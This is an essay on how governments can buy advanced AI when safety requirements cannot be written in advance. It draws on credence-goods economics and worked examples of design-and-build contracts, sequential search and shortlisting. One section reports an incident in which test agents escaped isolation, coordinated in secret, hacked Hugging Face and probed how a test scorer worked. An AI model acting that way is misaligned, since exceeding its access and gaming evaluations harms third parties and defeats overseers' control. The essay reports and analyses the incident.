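# Government procurement of advanced AI when safety requirements cannot be specified in advance

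## Why a government cannot write the safety requirements before it buys

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside firms. American governments get most of their AI this way. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in use at federal agencies. Johnson, Silva and colleagues studied seven US cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), and five of them could not build their own AI. The buyer is a ministry, an agency or a city, and the vendor is the firm that designs and supplies the system.

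Procurement rules assume that the buyer can specify what it wants. A government buying an advanced AI system can usually say what the system should do, but often only the vendor is in a position to work out what would make it safe. The government may also be unable to tell afterwards whether the vendor did that work.

### The ordinary tender

A tender begins when officials decide what they need and write a specification, which lists what the purchase must be and do. Vendors respond with bids, which officials score. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. The winner signs a contract that fixes a price and sets out duties a court can enforce. On delivery, the buyer runs an acceptance test and, if the product passes,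 pays for it and starts using it.

Every later stage of a purchase depends on the specification. Officials score bids against it, lawyers turn it into contractual duties, and the acceptance test compares the delivered product with it. This works well for a school bus because a city can specify the number of seats and the braking distance, and a test driver can check both before the city pays.

Parts of an AI system can be specified in the same way. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a case-handling system that must let a human official override every recommendation and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. Anyone can test these requirements by using the system. But the paper also finds that tender documents rarely turn principles such as transparency and human oversight into requirements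 like these, so vendors end up making the design choices themselves.

A requirement that an AI system "must not cause harm" leaves officials with nothing to score and testers with no test to run. A contract requirement works only if it is verifiable, meaning that one side could prove to a court or an arbitrator whether the other had met it.

Later steps in procurement cannot make up for a gap in the specification, and AI makes each of them weaker still. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, points out in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* that if the vendor has not yet built the product, officials have nothing to test or compare when they choose between bids. They have to judge the firm instead. Even if the product exists, officials may not be able to try it before paying. The cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had to sign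 a contract before they could use the system at all. An acceptance test covers the system only as it is on the day of the test. Abbasi and colleagues note that its behaviour can change when the vendor updates the model or when the incoming data change. A buyer can hardly specify future upgrades when, in CGD's words, "even vendors cannot predict how the technology will evolve".

### What the vendor could find out and the buyer could not

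A gap in the specification can have two causes. The vendor may be able to discover what the system needs, but only through work that the buyer can neither do nor check. The buyer then has to get the vendor to do that work and report it honestly, and money and competition may help. Or nobody, including the vendor, may know yet what the system needs. In that case, paying for design work cannot produce the missing knowledge, and the buyer needs ways to notice problems, stop the system and change the terms as people learn more.

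Economists have spent half a century studying goods whose sellers are better informed than the buyers. They call them credence goods, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Phillip Nelson had earlier sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his classes with petrol, whose qualities everybody knows, clothes, which people inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge only after opening the bottle. A credence good is worse for the buyer than wine, because the seller can find out what the buyer needs while the buyer cannot, and the buyer may be unable to check even after use.

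Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the standard example of car repair. In what they call overtreatment, a car needs only a motor adjustment, but the mechanic replaces the whole engine. The car runs as it would have after the adjustment, so the owner cannot tell the difference. In undertreatment, the car needs serious work but gets a cheap fix. In overcharging, the mechanic correctly makes the cheap repair but bills for the expensive one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, name two ingredients of the problem: the customer lacks the expertise to assess the need, and it is cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the repair. The customer can typically see whether the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

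Some evidence suggests that sellers use this advantage. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino in which the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives.

Suppose a welfare office buys an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software itself, to process benefit claims. With enough testing, the vendor could learn which records the agent should be unable to open, which decisions need a human signature, and which kinds of letters from claimants cause it to act wrongly. The office could not learn these things itself. The vendor might present its findings as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use in this setting), but somebody at the office would still have to judge the argument. The vendor could commit counterparts of the garage's three frauds by leaving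 out safeguards the office needs, selling it an expensive monitoring system for a risk it does not face, or charging for tests that nobody ran.

A missing safeguard is harder for the office to notice than a botched repair is for the car owner. After a botched repair, the car usually still does not start, but an agent without a necessary safeguard may process claims well for a year or two, until an unusual case arises. Public works have the same problem. In *Contracting for Infrastructure Projects as Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Gong and Li (2015) observe that design defects often appear only after years of use, and conclude that a contract cannot make payment depend on whether the project met the government's need.

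Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed in 2006 that market prices can keep expert sellers honest, but only under three conditions. Customers must be alike, it must be costly to get a diagnosis from one firm and the repair from another, and either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the seller provided or the seller must be liable when the treatment falls short. Every earlier model they reviewed assumed either verifiability or liability. A government buying an AI agent may not be able to rely on this result, because it may have neither protection. It cannot easily verify how much safety work the vendor did, or hold the vendor liable for a shortfall it cannot prove.

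Their model also leaves out the effort of diagnosis, which may be a fair simplification for car repairs. Dulleck, Gong and Li include that effort by modelling a contractor that must work to produce the right design and a government that cannot observe whether it has done so. An AI vendor's search for the right safeguards looks much more like this than like a mechanic's quick inspection of a car.

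### What city officials managed to ask

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of the seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments and some in procurement. In cities that had not yet written AI standards into their purchasing, staff were often unsure "what questions to ask" a vendor. One team had bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give residents false information. The employee said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The industry knew by then that chatbots tend to make things up, so the vendor could have raised the risk. Several interviewees said vendors did not volunteer even basic information.

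Employees who knew what to ask vendors still could not always get a useful answer. A privacy specialist described asking for a model's R-squared, a statistic for how closely its predictions fit the data, and having no idea whether the answer was good. Vendors measured performance on their own private datasets, which made them hard to compare. Other vendors refused to answer, citing intellectual property. Three employees came to regret how they had negotiated a contract only after harms appeared in use, and cities often did not renegotiate.

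Some purchases went better. One vendor was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city rewrote its rules to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate. An IT director turned down a system when the vendor called basic performance figures proprietary. Her city's policy made that answer unacceptable, and she had the authority to act on it.

The sample is small, at nineteen people recruited through the researchers' personal contacts, and includes no vendors. It also leans towards large cities, which probably makes the picture too rosy if anything, since staff in smaller cities felt less prepared. A national defence ministry would presumably know more about what to ask. However, the interviews ended in mid-2024 and concerned tools such as chatbots, transcription software and gunshot detectors, which are far easier to anticipate than an agent acting on its own. Any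 reform of tenders would also have limited effect, because much of the AI in these cities never went through one. It was free, or cheap enough for an employee to buy on a purchasing card, or it came in under another government's contract.

### What nobody knew

An incident in July 2026 shows the other cause of a gap in the specification. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in environments it had closed off from the internet. The models, running as agents, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was unaware of this at the time.

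METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the episode with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some put their own assigned task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers.

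A careful purchaser might well have required that an agent stay out of other people's computers, and might also have required that it be isolated from the internet. I doubt any purchaser would have written that agents with separate tasks must not form a group, divide the labour, and attack an uninvolved company to learn how an examiner marks their work.

Without such a requirement in the specification, bidders would not have offered a safeguard against that behaviour, and acceptance tests would not have checked for it.

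The vendor could not have learned what to build from a general ban on unauthorised access, though such a ban would perhaps have been enough for assigning blame afterwards. OpenAI already applied that general rule through controls meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another, but the agents got around them.

It is less clear how far the behaviour was unknown. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed early signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. So part of the ignorance came from a failure to pass information along inside the vendor. But specialists had not foreseen the behaviour either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, devoted part of her account in Planned Obsolescence to what had surprised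 her.

The incident is limited evidence about purchased systems because the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. METR's figures are also approximate. Its team spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

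Since the reports came out in August 2026, any vendor has been able to test for this kind of collaboration, and any buyer has been able to ask about it. The behaviour is no longer undiscovered, but the buyer still cannot easily tell whether the vendor tested thoroughly, which is an ordinary credence problem. A government that signs a contract for several years should expect other behaviours to be discovered in the same way while the contract runs.

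### Three ways to buy

A buyer that cannot write the safety requirements has to get them from vendors as part of a design, which is the vendor's proposal for what the system must be and do, including its safeguards. The buyer can do this in three ways, which economists have ranked under various assumptions about costs and information.

In a design-and-build contract, the buyer hires one vendor to work out what the system needs and then supply it.

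In a sequential search, the buyer asks one vendor at a time for a design and stops when it receives one it is willing to accept.

In competitive bidding with shortlisting, the buyer picks a few vendors from the applicants and has them prepare designs at the same time. It pays them for the design work only if a condition stated in advance is met. The condition has to be something the buyer can observe, because the buyer cannot observe the vendors' effort. Dulleck and colleagues study a version with two shortlisted vendors.

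## Three ways to buy a design the buyer cannot judge

Dulleck and colleagues compare these procedures using a model in which a government buys an infrastructure project and cannot observe vendors' costly design effort. A vendor may propose a full design, a construction plan, or only a method for reaching an outcome the government has specified. Buying AI is probably closest to the last, since the buyer can usually say what the system should do.

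In the model, the government first chooses how it will buy. One or more vendors then decide how much design work to do, and each submits a bid that includes a design. The government picks a vendor, which builds the project. No payment can depend on whether the design met the government's need.

In most earlier models of procurement with a design phase, according to Dulleck and colleagues, either design is free or the buyer can observe the vendor's effort and pay a fair fee for it. A vendor in these models cannot take the fee and skip the work, so the problem of hidden effort does not arise.

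The government in the model also needs the vendors, because if it picked a design itself, without guidance, it would always pick the wrong one (Bester and Ouyang, 2018, *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability*).

In the basic version of the model, all vendors have the same building cost and everyone knows it. This is not very realistic, but it isolates the design problem. The buyer knows that every vendor would charge the same, so it would ask for a second design only because it doubts the first.

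### What the three versions claim

Dulleck and colleagues released the paper three times, and the ranking in the abstract became narrower. In the abstract of the 2011 working paper, they claimed that shortlisting two vendors and paying both a conditional fee outperforms sequential search and design-and-build. They wrote that this is because design-and-build "leads to minimum design effort" and sequential search "suffers from a commitment problem", meaning that the buyer cannot convince vendors it will follow through once doing so is no longer in its interest.

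In the abstract of the 2013 conference version, Dulleck and colleagues still claimed that the procedure was superior to both rivals. By the 2015 journal version, they had renamed the procedure "simultaneous bidding". In that version's abstract, they claimed only that it outperforms sequential search and no longer mentioned design-and-build.

The earlier result could still be right despite the omission. Design-and-build does so badly under these assumptions that reporting this may have added little to a journal article. But the 2015 abstract does not make the claim, so the abstracts to cite against design-and-build are those of 2011 and 2013.

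All of these rankings compare whole procedures under stated assumptions, and this section takes them from the papers' abstracts. The numbers in the rest of the section are invented and do not come from Dulleck and colleagues. They illustrate how each incentive works but cannot prove the ranking.

### One vendor and one contract

Suppose that four designs are possible, that each is equally likely to be right, and that a vendor can find the right one by spending 3 million on design work. Each design costs 20 million to build. (All amounts from here on are in millions.)

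The buyer signs a design-and-build contract with one vendor for 25. Building the system costs the vendor 20 and the design work costs 3, which leaves a profit of 2. If the vendor skips the design work and builds a design picked at random, it keeps 5. Either way, the buyer sees a finished system and a confident design document and pays the same 25, so the vendor earns more by guessing.

Paying more for safety under such a contract raises the vendor's profit but gives it no reason to look for hazards. At a price of 30, the vendor keeps 7 if it does the work and 10 if it guesses. The difference is 3 at any price, because the vendor is paid the same amount either way.

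Competition for the contract makes things worse for an honest firm. A vendor that intends to do the design work must bid at least 23 to cover its costs, while one that intends to guess can bid 20. The proposals look equally good to the buyer, so it takes the cheaper one. Bester and Ouyang, drawing on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey, make the general point that when customers can neither verify the treatment nor hold the expert liable, a credence market becomes a market for lemons, where quality falls or trade stops.

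Since all four designs cost the same to build, the vendor earns the same profit on each and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. It therefore has no motive for the mechanic's fraud of replacing an engine that needed only an adjustment. But if it doesn't already know which design is right, it also has no financial reason to find out.

"Minimum" effort may still be more than none, because a vendor has to produce a document that looks like a design, and a reputable firm may do some of the work to protect its name or out of professional pride. In the model, the contract itself adds nothing to those motives. A contract with a single vendor can get more effort if payment depends on something that effort affects, as in Bester and Ouyang's own model, where the buyer can see whether a treatment succeeded.

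### Asking one vendor at a time

A buyer that approaches vendors one at a time appears able to threaten to take the first vendor's design to a second vendor, and to turn the first one down if the two disagree.

Suppose the buyer pays the first vendor 8 above its building cost if the buyer accepts the design, and nothing if the buyer rejects it. A second opinion costs the buyer 5, and we generously assume it is always right. If the first vendor is certain it will be checked, it earns 8 − 3 = 5 by doing the work, which costs it 3. If it guesses instead, it has a one in four chance of earning 8, or 2 on average, so it does better by doing the work.

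But the buyer can follow the same reasoning. If the prospect of a check made the first vendor do the work, then the first design is right, and a second opinion would cost 5 to confirm what the buyer already knows. So the buyer doesn't get one. The vendor expects this and guesses, because an unchecked guess earns 8 and work earns 5.

The buyer might sincerely intend to check when it announces the procedure. But once the first design arrives, checking it wastes money if the threat of a check has already worked. Telling the vendor more firmly that a check will follow does not change what the buyer will want to do later.

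Sequential search can still produce some effort if the buyer and the vendor both act unpredictably. Suppose the buyer orders a second opinion in a random half of its purchases. A vendor that guesses then earns 8 when there is no second opinion and 2 on average when there is, for an overall average of 5. Working also earns the vendor 5, so it is willing to work some of the time.

But the buyer will decide at random whether to check only if the expected gain from checking equals the cost. Suppose the right design is worth 32 more to the buyer than a wrong one. Catching a wrong design then gains the buyer 40: the 32 plus the 8 it no longer owes the first vendor. A check that costs 5 therefore breaks even when the first design is wrong one time in eight. A vendor that skips the work and guesses is wrong three times in four, so the vendor must be skipping the work in one purchase out of six. Half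 of the wrong designs go unchecked, so the buyer builds a wrong design in one purchase out of sixteen.

Checking is worth the money only if some shirking remains. This is the milder form of the commitment problem, and the size of the loss depends on the numbers used. If second opinions were cheap enough, the sequential buyer in this example could spend less than a buyer that always commissions two designs, which is one reason the example cannot replace the proof.

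The same circular problem arises when experts know the answer but might lie about it. Customers who expect honest advice do not seek a second opinion, and if no customer seeks one, an expert can recommend the most profitable service without losing business. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, examined how customers' search for several opinions and experts' concern for reputation can each discipline experts. He found that search can lead experts to specialise in different levels of service, and that whether search or reputation disciplines them depends on the cost to a customer of searching and obtaining a diagnosis. This suggests that a vendor with many future government customers may behave better than the numbers above imply, provided those customers would find out if its design was wrong.

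Some experimental evidence suggests that the availability of a second opinion can do harm. In the four experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was of low quality, and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get. The experiments tested individual advisers, so the result may not carry over to a firm bidding for a public contract, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Still, it is some reason to think that keeping a second vendor in reserve could harm the buyer.

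A buyer could bind itself in advance. A legislature could require a second design for every AI purchase above a certain value, or an audit office with its own budget and no interest in saving the agency's money could order the checks. A buyer under such a rule pays for two designs every time, as a buyer that shortlists does.

### Paying two vendors when their designs agree

A buyer that shortlists two vendors commissions both designs before seeing either, so it never has to decide, after seeing the first, whether paying for a second would be a waste of money. It can also check whether the two designs match, even if it cannot judge either one on its own.

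Dulleck and colleagues describe the payment in the 2015 abstract as "contingent compensation of both contractors on design efforts". The buyer cannot observe effort, so for the contract to work, payment must depend on something observable that effort influences. The abstracts do not specify this measure. Agreement between the two designs is the simplest candidate, and the example below uses it.

As before, there are four equally likely designs and the design cost is 3. The buyer promises each of the two vendors a fee *w* if their designs agree and nothing if they differ. The buyer knows the building cost and pays exactly that, so nobody profits from building.

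Take a vendor that expects its rival to do the work. The rival will submit the right design. If the vendor also works, the designs agree for certain and it earns *w* − 3. If it guesses, the designs agree one time in four and it earns *w*/4 on average. Working is at least as good when

*w* − 3 ≥ *w*/4,

which means that *w* must be at least 4. The buyer pays 8 in fees, each vendor clears 1 after its costs, and the buyer gets the right design without having judged anything beyond whether two documents propose the same thing. At exactly 4 the vendor is indifferent, so a careful buyer would pay slightly more.

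With *n* equally likely designs and a design cost of *c*, the minimum fee is *cn*/(*n* − 1). If *c* is 3, the minimum fee for two possible designs is 6, because a guess succeeds half the time. For a hundred designs it is just over 3, so the vendors earn almost nothing beyond their costs. As *n* grows, the chance that a guess matches approaches zero, which corresponds to Bester and Ouyang's description of the original model. Paying for agreement therefore works best when the right answer is hard to guess.

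The separate design fee matters because a buyer that knows the building cost can hold the winner's price down to it, leaving no profit to cover the vendor's design work. The buyer could instead offer the winner a profitable building contract, and award it by lot when the designs agree. A profit of 8 with an even chance of winning is worth 4 to each vendor, the same as the fee. But the buyer would then have to refuse to award the contract when the designs differ. A welfare office with a backlog of claims might award it anyway, so the commitment problem would return. A fee written into an enforceable contract is more credible. Shen (2025) models a related situation, in which a principal takes advice from several experts and then hires one of them to act for her.

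### The same answer without the work

The buyer in the example pays each vendor for matching its rival's design, whether or not the design is right. Suppose the industry has a stock answer, a design that every firm would name if asked without notice. If both vendors submit it without doing any work, their designs match and each keeps the full 4, compared with the 1 each would have cleared if both had worked.

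The table gives a vendor's average earnings, after its costs, when the fee is 4.

| | Rival does the work | Rival guesses at random | Rival gives the stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor does the work** | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **Vendor guesses at random** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Vendor gives the stock answer** | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An honest vendor has reason to do the work only if it expects its rival to do the same. A vendor that does the work while its rival gives the stock answer will usually find a different design and lose its fee, so it loses 2 on average. If each vendor expects the other to give the stock answer, neither gains by doing anything else.

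A higher fee does not remove the temptation to recite, because each vendor earns *w* − 3 if both work and *w* if both recite, a difference of 3 at any fee. The buyer cannot tell which happened, since two identical proposals arrive either way. But the shared design is certain to be right if the vendors worked and has a one in four chance of being right if they recited.

This can happen without either vendor breaking the law or contacting the other. They only need to share an idea of what a respectable answer looks like. Competition authorities look for secret agreements between bidders, and in this case there may not be one.

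AI vendors have many such ideas in common. Two firms bidding to supply the welfare office's agent may build on the same underlying model, run the same public benchmarks and hire people trained in the same few places. If both propose human review of refusals, a log of decisions and a standard set of tests against malicious inputs, they may have studied the office's benefit claims separately and reached the same view, or each may have reused the safety chapter from its last bid.

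Shared methods can lead even diligent vendors to make the same mistake. Suppose the usual benchmark leads every vendor to the same wrong design in one project out of five. Two diligent vendors will agree on every project and earn their fees, and the buyer will build the wrong system in a fifth of its projects on the recommendation of both. No fee can fix this, because the vendors did everything the buyer was paying for.

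None of the three abstracts mentions coordination between the shortlisted vendors or errors they have in common. The ranking is therefore safest to apply where two vendors reach their designs independently, and a buyer that relies on it should check that they do before drawing up a shortlist. The buyer could decline to shortlist two firms that build on the same model, or ask each firm for the test results behind its proposal. Test results are harder to produce by rote than a proposal, though city officials who asked for such evidence were sometimes refused.

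If the buyer can find an outside body able to test designs against the truth, it could also have some of them tested and withhold both fees when the agreed design fails. Two reciting vendors would then lose their fees in three out of four tests. With a fee of 8, the buyer would have to test half of its purchases for the pair to earn as much by working as by reciting. The sequential buyer had to check its single vendor at the same rate for the same fee, so a second vendor gives the buyer no more control if both vendors have the same stock answer.

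### When the standard answer is usually right

A standard package of safeguards will often be adequate, and the buyer pays for design work to find the exceptional case where it is not. The assumption of four equally likely designs therefore fits most AI purchases poorly.

Suppose the standard package is right with probability *p*. A vendor that submits it without doing the work will match a hard-working rival with the same probability, so the fee *w* must satisfy *w* − 3 ≥ *pw*, or *w* ≥ 3/(1 − *p*). The fee must therefore rise as the hazard that makes the standard package wrong becomes rarer. If the package is right seven times in ten, the fee must be at least 10. If it is right nine times in ten, the fee must be at least 30, and the buyer pays two vendors at least 60 in total for work that costs them 6.

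A buyer could reduce this bill by listing the standard safeguards itself and paying each vendor a design fee only when both report the same need beyond them. Two vendors that recite the standard package would then earn no fee. If the standard package is right nine times in ten and there are many possible exceptions, a fee of slightly over 30 is enough to make the work worthwhile. The buyer pays it in only one purchase out of ten, so each vendor costs it a little over 3 on average.

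Under the revised fee, vendors that can coordinate gain from inventing an exception, and a hazard in the news would be an obvious one to choose. The buyer would then pay for safeguards against a risk it does not face, a problem known as overtreatment in the literature on car repair.

Baumann and Rasch (2023) observe in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* that a bad recommendation, which others had treated as a sign of fraud, may be an honest error caused by an uncertain or inaccurate diagnosis. A small change to the first example shows how such errors affect payment for agreement.

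The earlier example had four equally likely designs. If a vendor that does the work finds the right one only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other three at random, two working vendors agree about 65% of the time. The minimum fee rises from 4 to about 7.4, because work no longer guarantees a match. In about a third of purchases, the buyer has to refuse payment to two firms that both did the work, and it still does not know which design to build. When the designs agree, the shared design is right about 98% of the time.

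The scheme barely works when accuracy is 50%. Two vendors who both use the tests agree one time in three, only slightly more often than a guesser would match either of them. When they do agree, their design is wrong a quarter of the time. The minimum fee also rises to 36. The buyer may do better to spend its money on improving the tests than on paying vendors to use them.

### Second opinions and price competition

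The idea of consulting a second expert to discipline the first one's effort is older than the infrastructure model. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003), which Dulleck and colleagues cite in their working paper, studies a market in which experts compete by offering contracts and a customer may gather several opinions. An expert must make a costly effort to identify the service the customer needs, and the customer cannot observe that effort.

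Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find a trade-off between price competition and effort. The market falls short of the second best, which is the best outcome possible when effort is hidden. Limiting price competition through price controls makes people better off.

Such a conflict can arise with the numbers from the agreement example, although this is not Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's own argument. Suppose each expert needs a margin of 4 to make the work worthwhile. A customer who believes that all the experts are diligent will choose the cheapest, so one expert cuts its margin to 3.5 and the others follow. At that margin, an expert that works clears 0.5 and one that guesses makes 0.875 on average, so they all stop working. Each customer was right to prefer the lower price while the experts were diligent, but the customers' combined choices removed the margin that kept the experts diligent. A price floor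 at 4 would have prevented this.

This result is awkward for governments because procurement officials usually treat a lower price as a success. It suggests pricing the design work separately from the system. The buyer can fix the design fee in the tender, forbid vendors to undercut it, and let them compete on what they charge to build. A large public buyer can do this without a regulator because it writes its own terms. An official who invites bids on the design fee, or awards the contract to whoever offers to do the safety work for free, will probably get a stock answer.

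The two models differ on verifiability. Bester and Ouyang place Pesendorfer and Wolinsky among the articles that assume it, so customers in that model can at least avoid paying for a service they never received. The welfare office has less protection if it cannot tell a thorough safeguard from a token one, so competing opinions may not give it even the limited discipline they provide in that model.

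### Which assumptions hold for AI

Judging by the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, hidden effort is the assumption that best fits AI purchases. But an outsider can observe part of a vendor's work if the vendor allows it, as METR's investigators did when they read transcripts on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face incident. A buyer with such access could pay for the work directly and would have less need for a rival design.

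The assumption that nobody can verify the outcome is true for only some parts of an AI system. If a chatbot gives residents false information every day, the buyer can find the errors in the logs, and a contract can make payment depend on the error rate. A missing safeguard against a rare case leaves no such record. The argument for paying two vendors depends on failures like this one. For routine accuracy, the buyer can measure the results directly and doesn't need to pay a second vendor.

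Design work also has to be able to find the right answer, or at least improve the odds of finding it. That is plausible for many of the welfare office's needs, but not for behaviour that no one has yet seen. If a buyer had asked two vendors before July 2026 what safeguards a group of isolated agents needed, both would probably have left out protection against the agents finding a way to organise themselves. The buyer would have paid both fees and been less likely to suspect the gap because the two designs agreed.

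Comparing the designs is a bigger task than the example suggests. Two vendors will never submit identical safety cases, so before they start work, somebody has to decide what counts as agreement. The office could break the design into separate questions and have both vendors answer each one in a fixed format. This would make the condition easier to prove to a court, but it would also limit the vendors to questions the office thought of, and the office turned to the vendors because it did not know what to ask.

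Paying vendors only when their designs agree penalizes a vendor that finds a problem its rival misses. If only one firm discovers that certain phrasings in a claimant's letter can make the agent release another person's file, the designs differ and neither firm earns the fee. The firm that found the problem would have done better to leave the finding out of its design. This drawback may be tolerable for ordinary design choices, because the scheme makes both firms work. But a safety hazard that only one vendor has found may be the most valuable thing the buyer could learn, and it needs a different kind of reward.

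The assumption that vendors have equal, publicly known building costs also looks doubtful. One vendor may already own most of the monitoring tools the agent needs, while another would have to develop them, and neither is likely to tell the buyer what the tools cost. A vendor may not know its own cost until it has worked out which safeguards the office requires. Dulleck and colleagues also consider this case, in which a buyer may do better by asking one vendor at a time.

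## How many vendors to shortlist, and when to ask one at a time

The second result of Dulleck and colleagues covers vendors whose building costs differ. Each vendor learns its own cost only after paying for the design, and the buyer does not see that cost.

A buyer in this position has two reasons to approach more than one vendor. A second design helps it judge the first, as before, and the second vendor may be cheaper. In their 2011 abstract, Dulleck and colleagues concluded that competitive bidding may need more than two vendors. They also concluded that asking vendors one at a time may work better than bidding, if designs are cheap enough that the buyer can credibly threaten to keep searching for a lower building cost.

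In 2013 Dulleck and colleagues wrote that sequential search may then also be better than design-and-build. The 2015 abstract compares sequential search only with simultaneous bidding and omits the point about needing more than two vendors. All three abstracts use "may", so the claim is only that the ranking for known costs can reverse.

### Searching for a low building cost

An invented example, not taken from Dulleck and colleagues, shows what the buyer gains by searching. Suppose each vendor's building cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60, independently of the others. All amounts in this example and those below are in millions. The buyer pays 5 for each design it requests, sees the building costs, and pays the chosen vendor exactly its building cost.

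If the buyer asks *n* vendors at once, the lowest of their building costs averages 60/(*n* + 1), so the buyer expects to pay

60/(*n* + 1) + 5*n*.

That comes to 35 for one vendor, 30 for two or three, and 32 for four, so the buyer should ask two or three.

Now suppose the buyer asks one vendor at a time and the best building cost so far is *x*. The next vendor has an *x*/60 chance of being cheaper and, if it is, saves the buyer *x*/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore *x*²/120, and another design is worth buying as long as this saving exceeds its price of 5. The saving equals the price at a building cost *r* where *r*²/120 = 5, so *r* is about 24.5. The buyer stops at the first vendor whose building cost is below *r*.

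The accepted cost averages 12.25. The buyer pays for about two and a half designs on average to find it, which adds another 12.25, so the expected total is 24.5. This is 5.5 less than the best simultaneous purchase, because the sequential buyer stops paying for designs once it finds one with an acceptable cost.

The example leaves out the quality of the designs and the vendors' mark-ups, but mark-ups are easy to add. If the buyer cannot see building costs and holds an ordinary auction, the winner is paid about as much as the second-cheapest vendor would have needed, which averages 120/(*n* + 1). Including payment for the designs, the buyer now expects to pay 50 with two vendors, 45 with three, 44 with four and 45 with five. The best number of vendors rises to four because each extra bidder also reduces the winner's mark-up. Two vendors are enough to compare designs, but may be too few to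 get a good price.

### Why cheap design makes the threat believable

In the invented example, a buyer whose first vendor needs 40 to build the system expects to save about 13 by asking another vendor, and asking costs 5. The buyer will therefore ask even if it completely trusts the first design, whereas it had no reason to do so when all vendors cost the same. Asking also gives the buyer a second design to compare with the first.

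A vendor deciding whether to do the design work can also calculate this. It does not yet know its building cost, but there is a 59% chance that the cost will exceed 24.5 and the buyer will turn to a rival. If each design cost 20, the buyer would accept any building cost below 49, and the chance would fall to 18%. At 30, the buyer would never look further, and the threat would be empty again. The strength of the threat depends on the price of a design relative to the spread in building costs.

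The order of events matters because a vendor that knew beforehand that it could build for 10 would also know that the buyer would stop there, and it could guess at the design with little risk. The threat is also weaker than 59% suggests. A vendor with a high building cost will often lose to a cheaper rival however good its design is, so it has less to lose from being caught with a bad one.

The example treats building cost as pure luck, but an AI system can also be cheaper because it leaves out safeguards. If a vendor submits a design for the benefits agent with no monitoring or human review, it will probably cost less to build, and a buyer that follows the stopping rule will accept it without seeing other designs, even though this is the kind of design that most needs comparison. A buyer that searches for a low cost should at least require the safeguards it already knows about before it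 compares prices, and treat an unusually cheap design as a reason to get another.

### What it costs to attract bids

Economists who study shortlisting usually assume that the buyer knows what it wants, and ask how many firms should go to the expense of bidding. *Procurement with Costly Bidding, Optimal Shortlisting, and Rebates* (Fan and Wolfstetter, 2006) gives the example of World Bank projects, where a technical proposal can easily cost $100,000 or more and the Bank typically invites up to six firms.

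In the basic model, identical contractors can each pay to prepare a bid, and only the winner can recover that money. If every contractor always bid, competition would push the price down to the cost of building, and none would recover the cost of bidding. If none bid, a single firm could enter and charge the most the buyer would pay. So each contractor decides at random whether to bid.

Inviting more than two vendors makes the buyer worse off. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 100 for a system that costs 50 to build, and each bid costs 10 to prepare. In the model's equilibrium with two invited vendors, each bids 80% of the time, the buyer gets no bid 4% of the time, and its average gain is 32. With three, each bids only 55% of the time, the buyer gets no bid 9% of the time, and its average gain falls to about 29. Fan and Wolfstetter conclude that the buyer should invite two.

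They also find that the buyer should not pay for the bids. If it refunds each of two vendors the 10 it costs to bid, both always bid and the price falls to 50, but the refunds total 20 and the buyer's gain drops to 30. The buyer spends less if losing vendors bear their own costs and recover them, over many tenders, from the margins on the contracts they win.

A payment to contractors can help when they differ, but only if the firms with higher building costs have lower bidding costs and the buyer prefers to shortlist them. Even then, charging the other firms an entry fee is always better than subsidising the preferred ones.

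Fan and Wolfstetter's result is an argument against refunding a vendor's bidding costs whatever it submits. It has little bearing on the conditional fee that Dulleck and colleagues recommend, which a careless vendor would probably lose. Every bid in Fan and Wolfstetter's model offers the same good, so a refund can change who bids and how often, but it can't improve the bids, as the conditional fee is meant to do.

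*Optimal Use of Rewards as Commitment Device When Bidding is Costly* (Hu, 2012) gives another reason to pay losers. A buyer that has announced a shortlist of two is tempted to invite a third firm quietly. Vendors expect this, so they bid less often and less competitively. If the buyer promises a reward to every firm it invites, each extra invitation costs it money, so vendors can believe the announcement. Hu shows that the best credible shortlist is again two.

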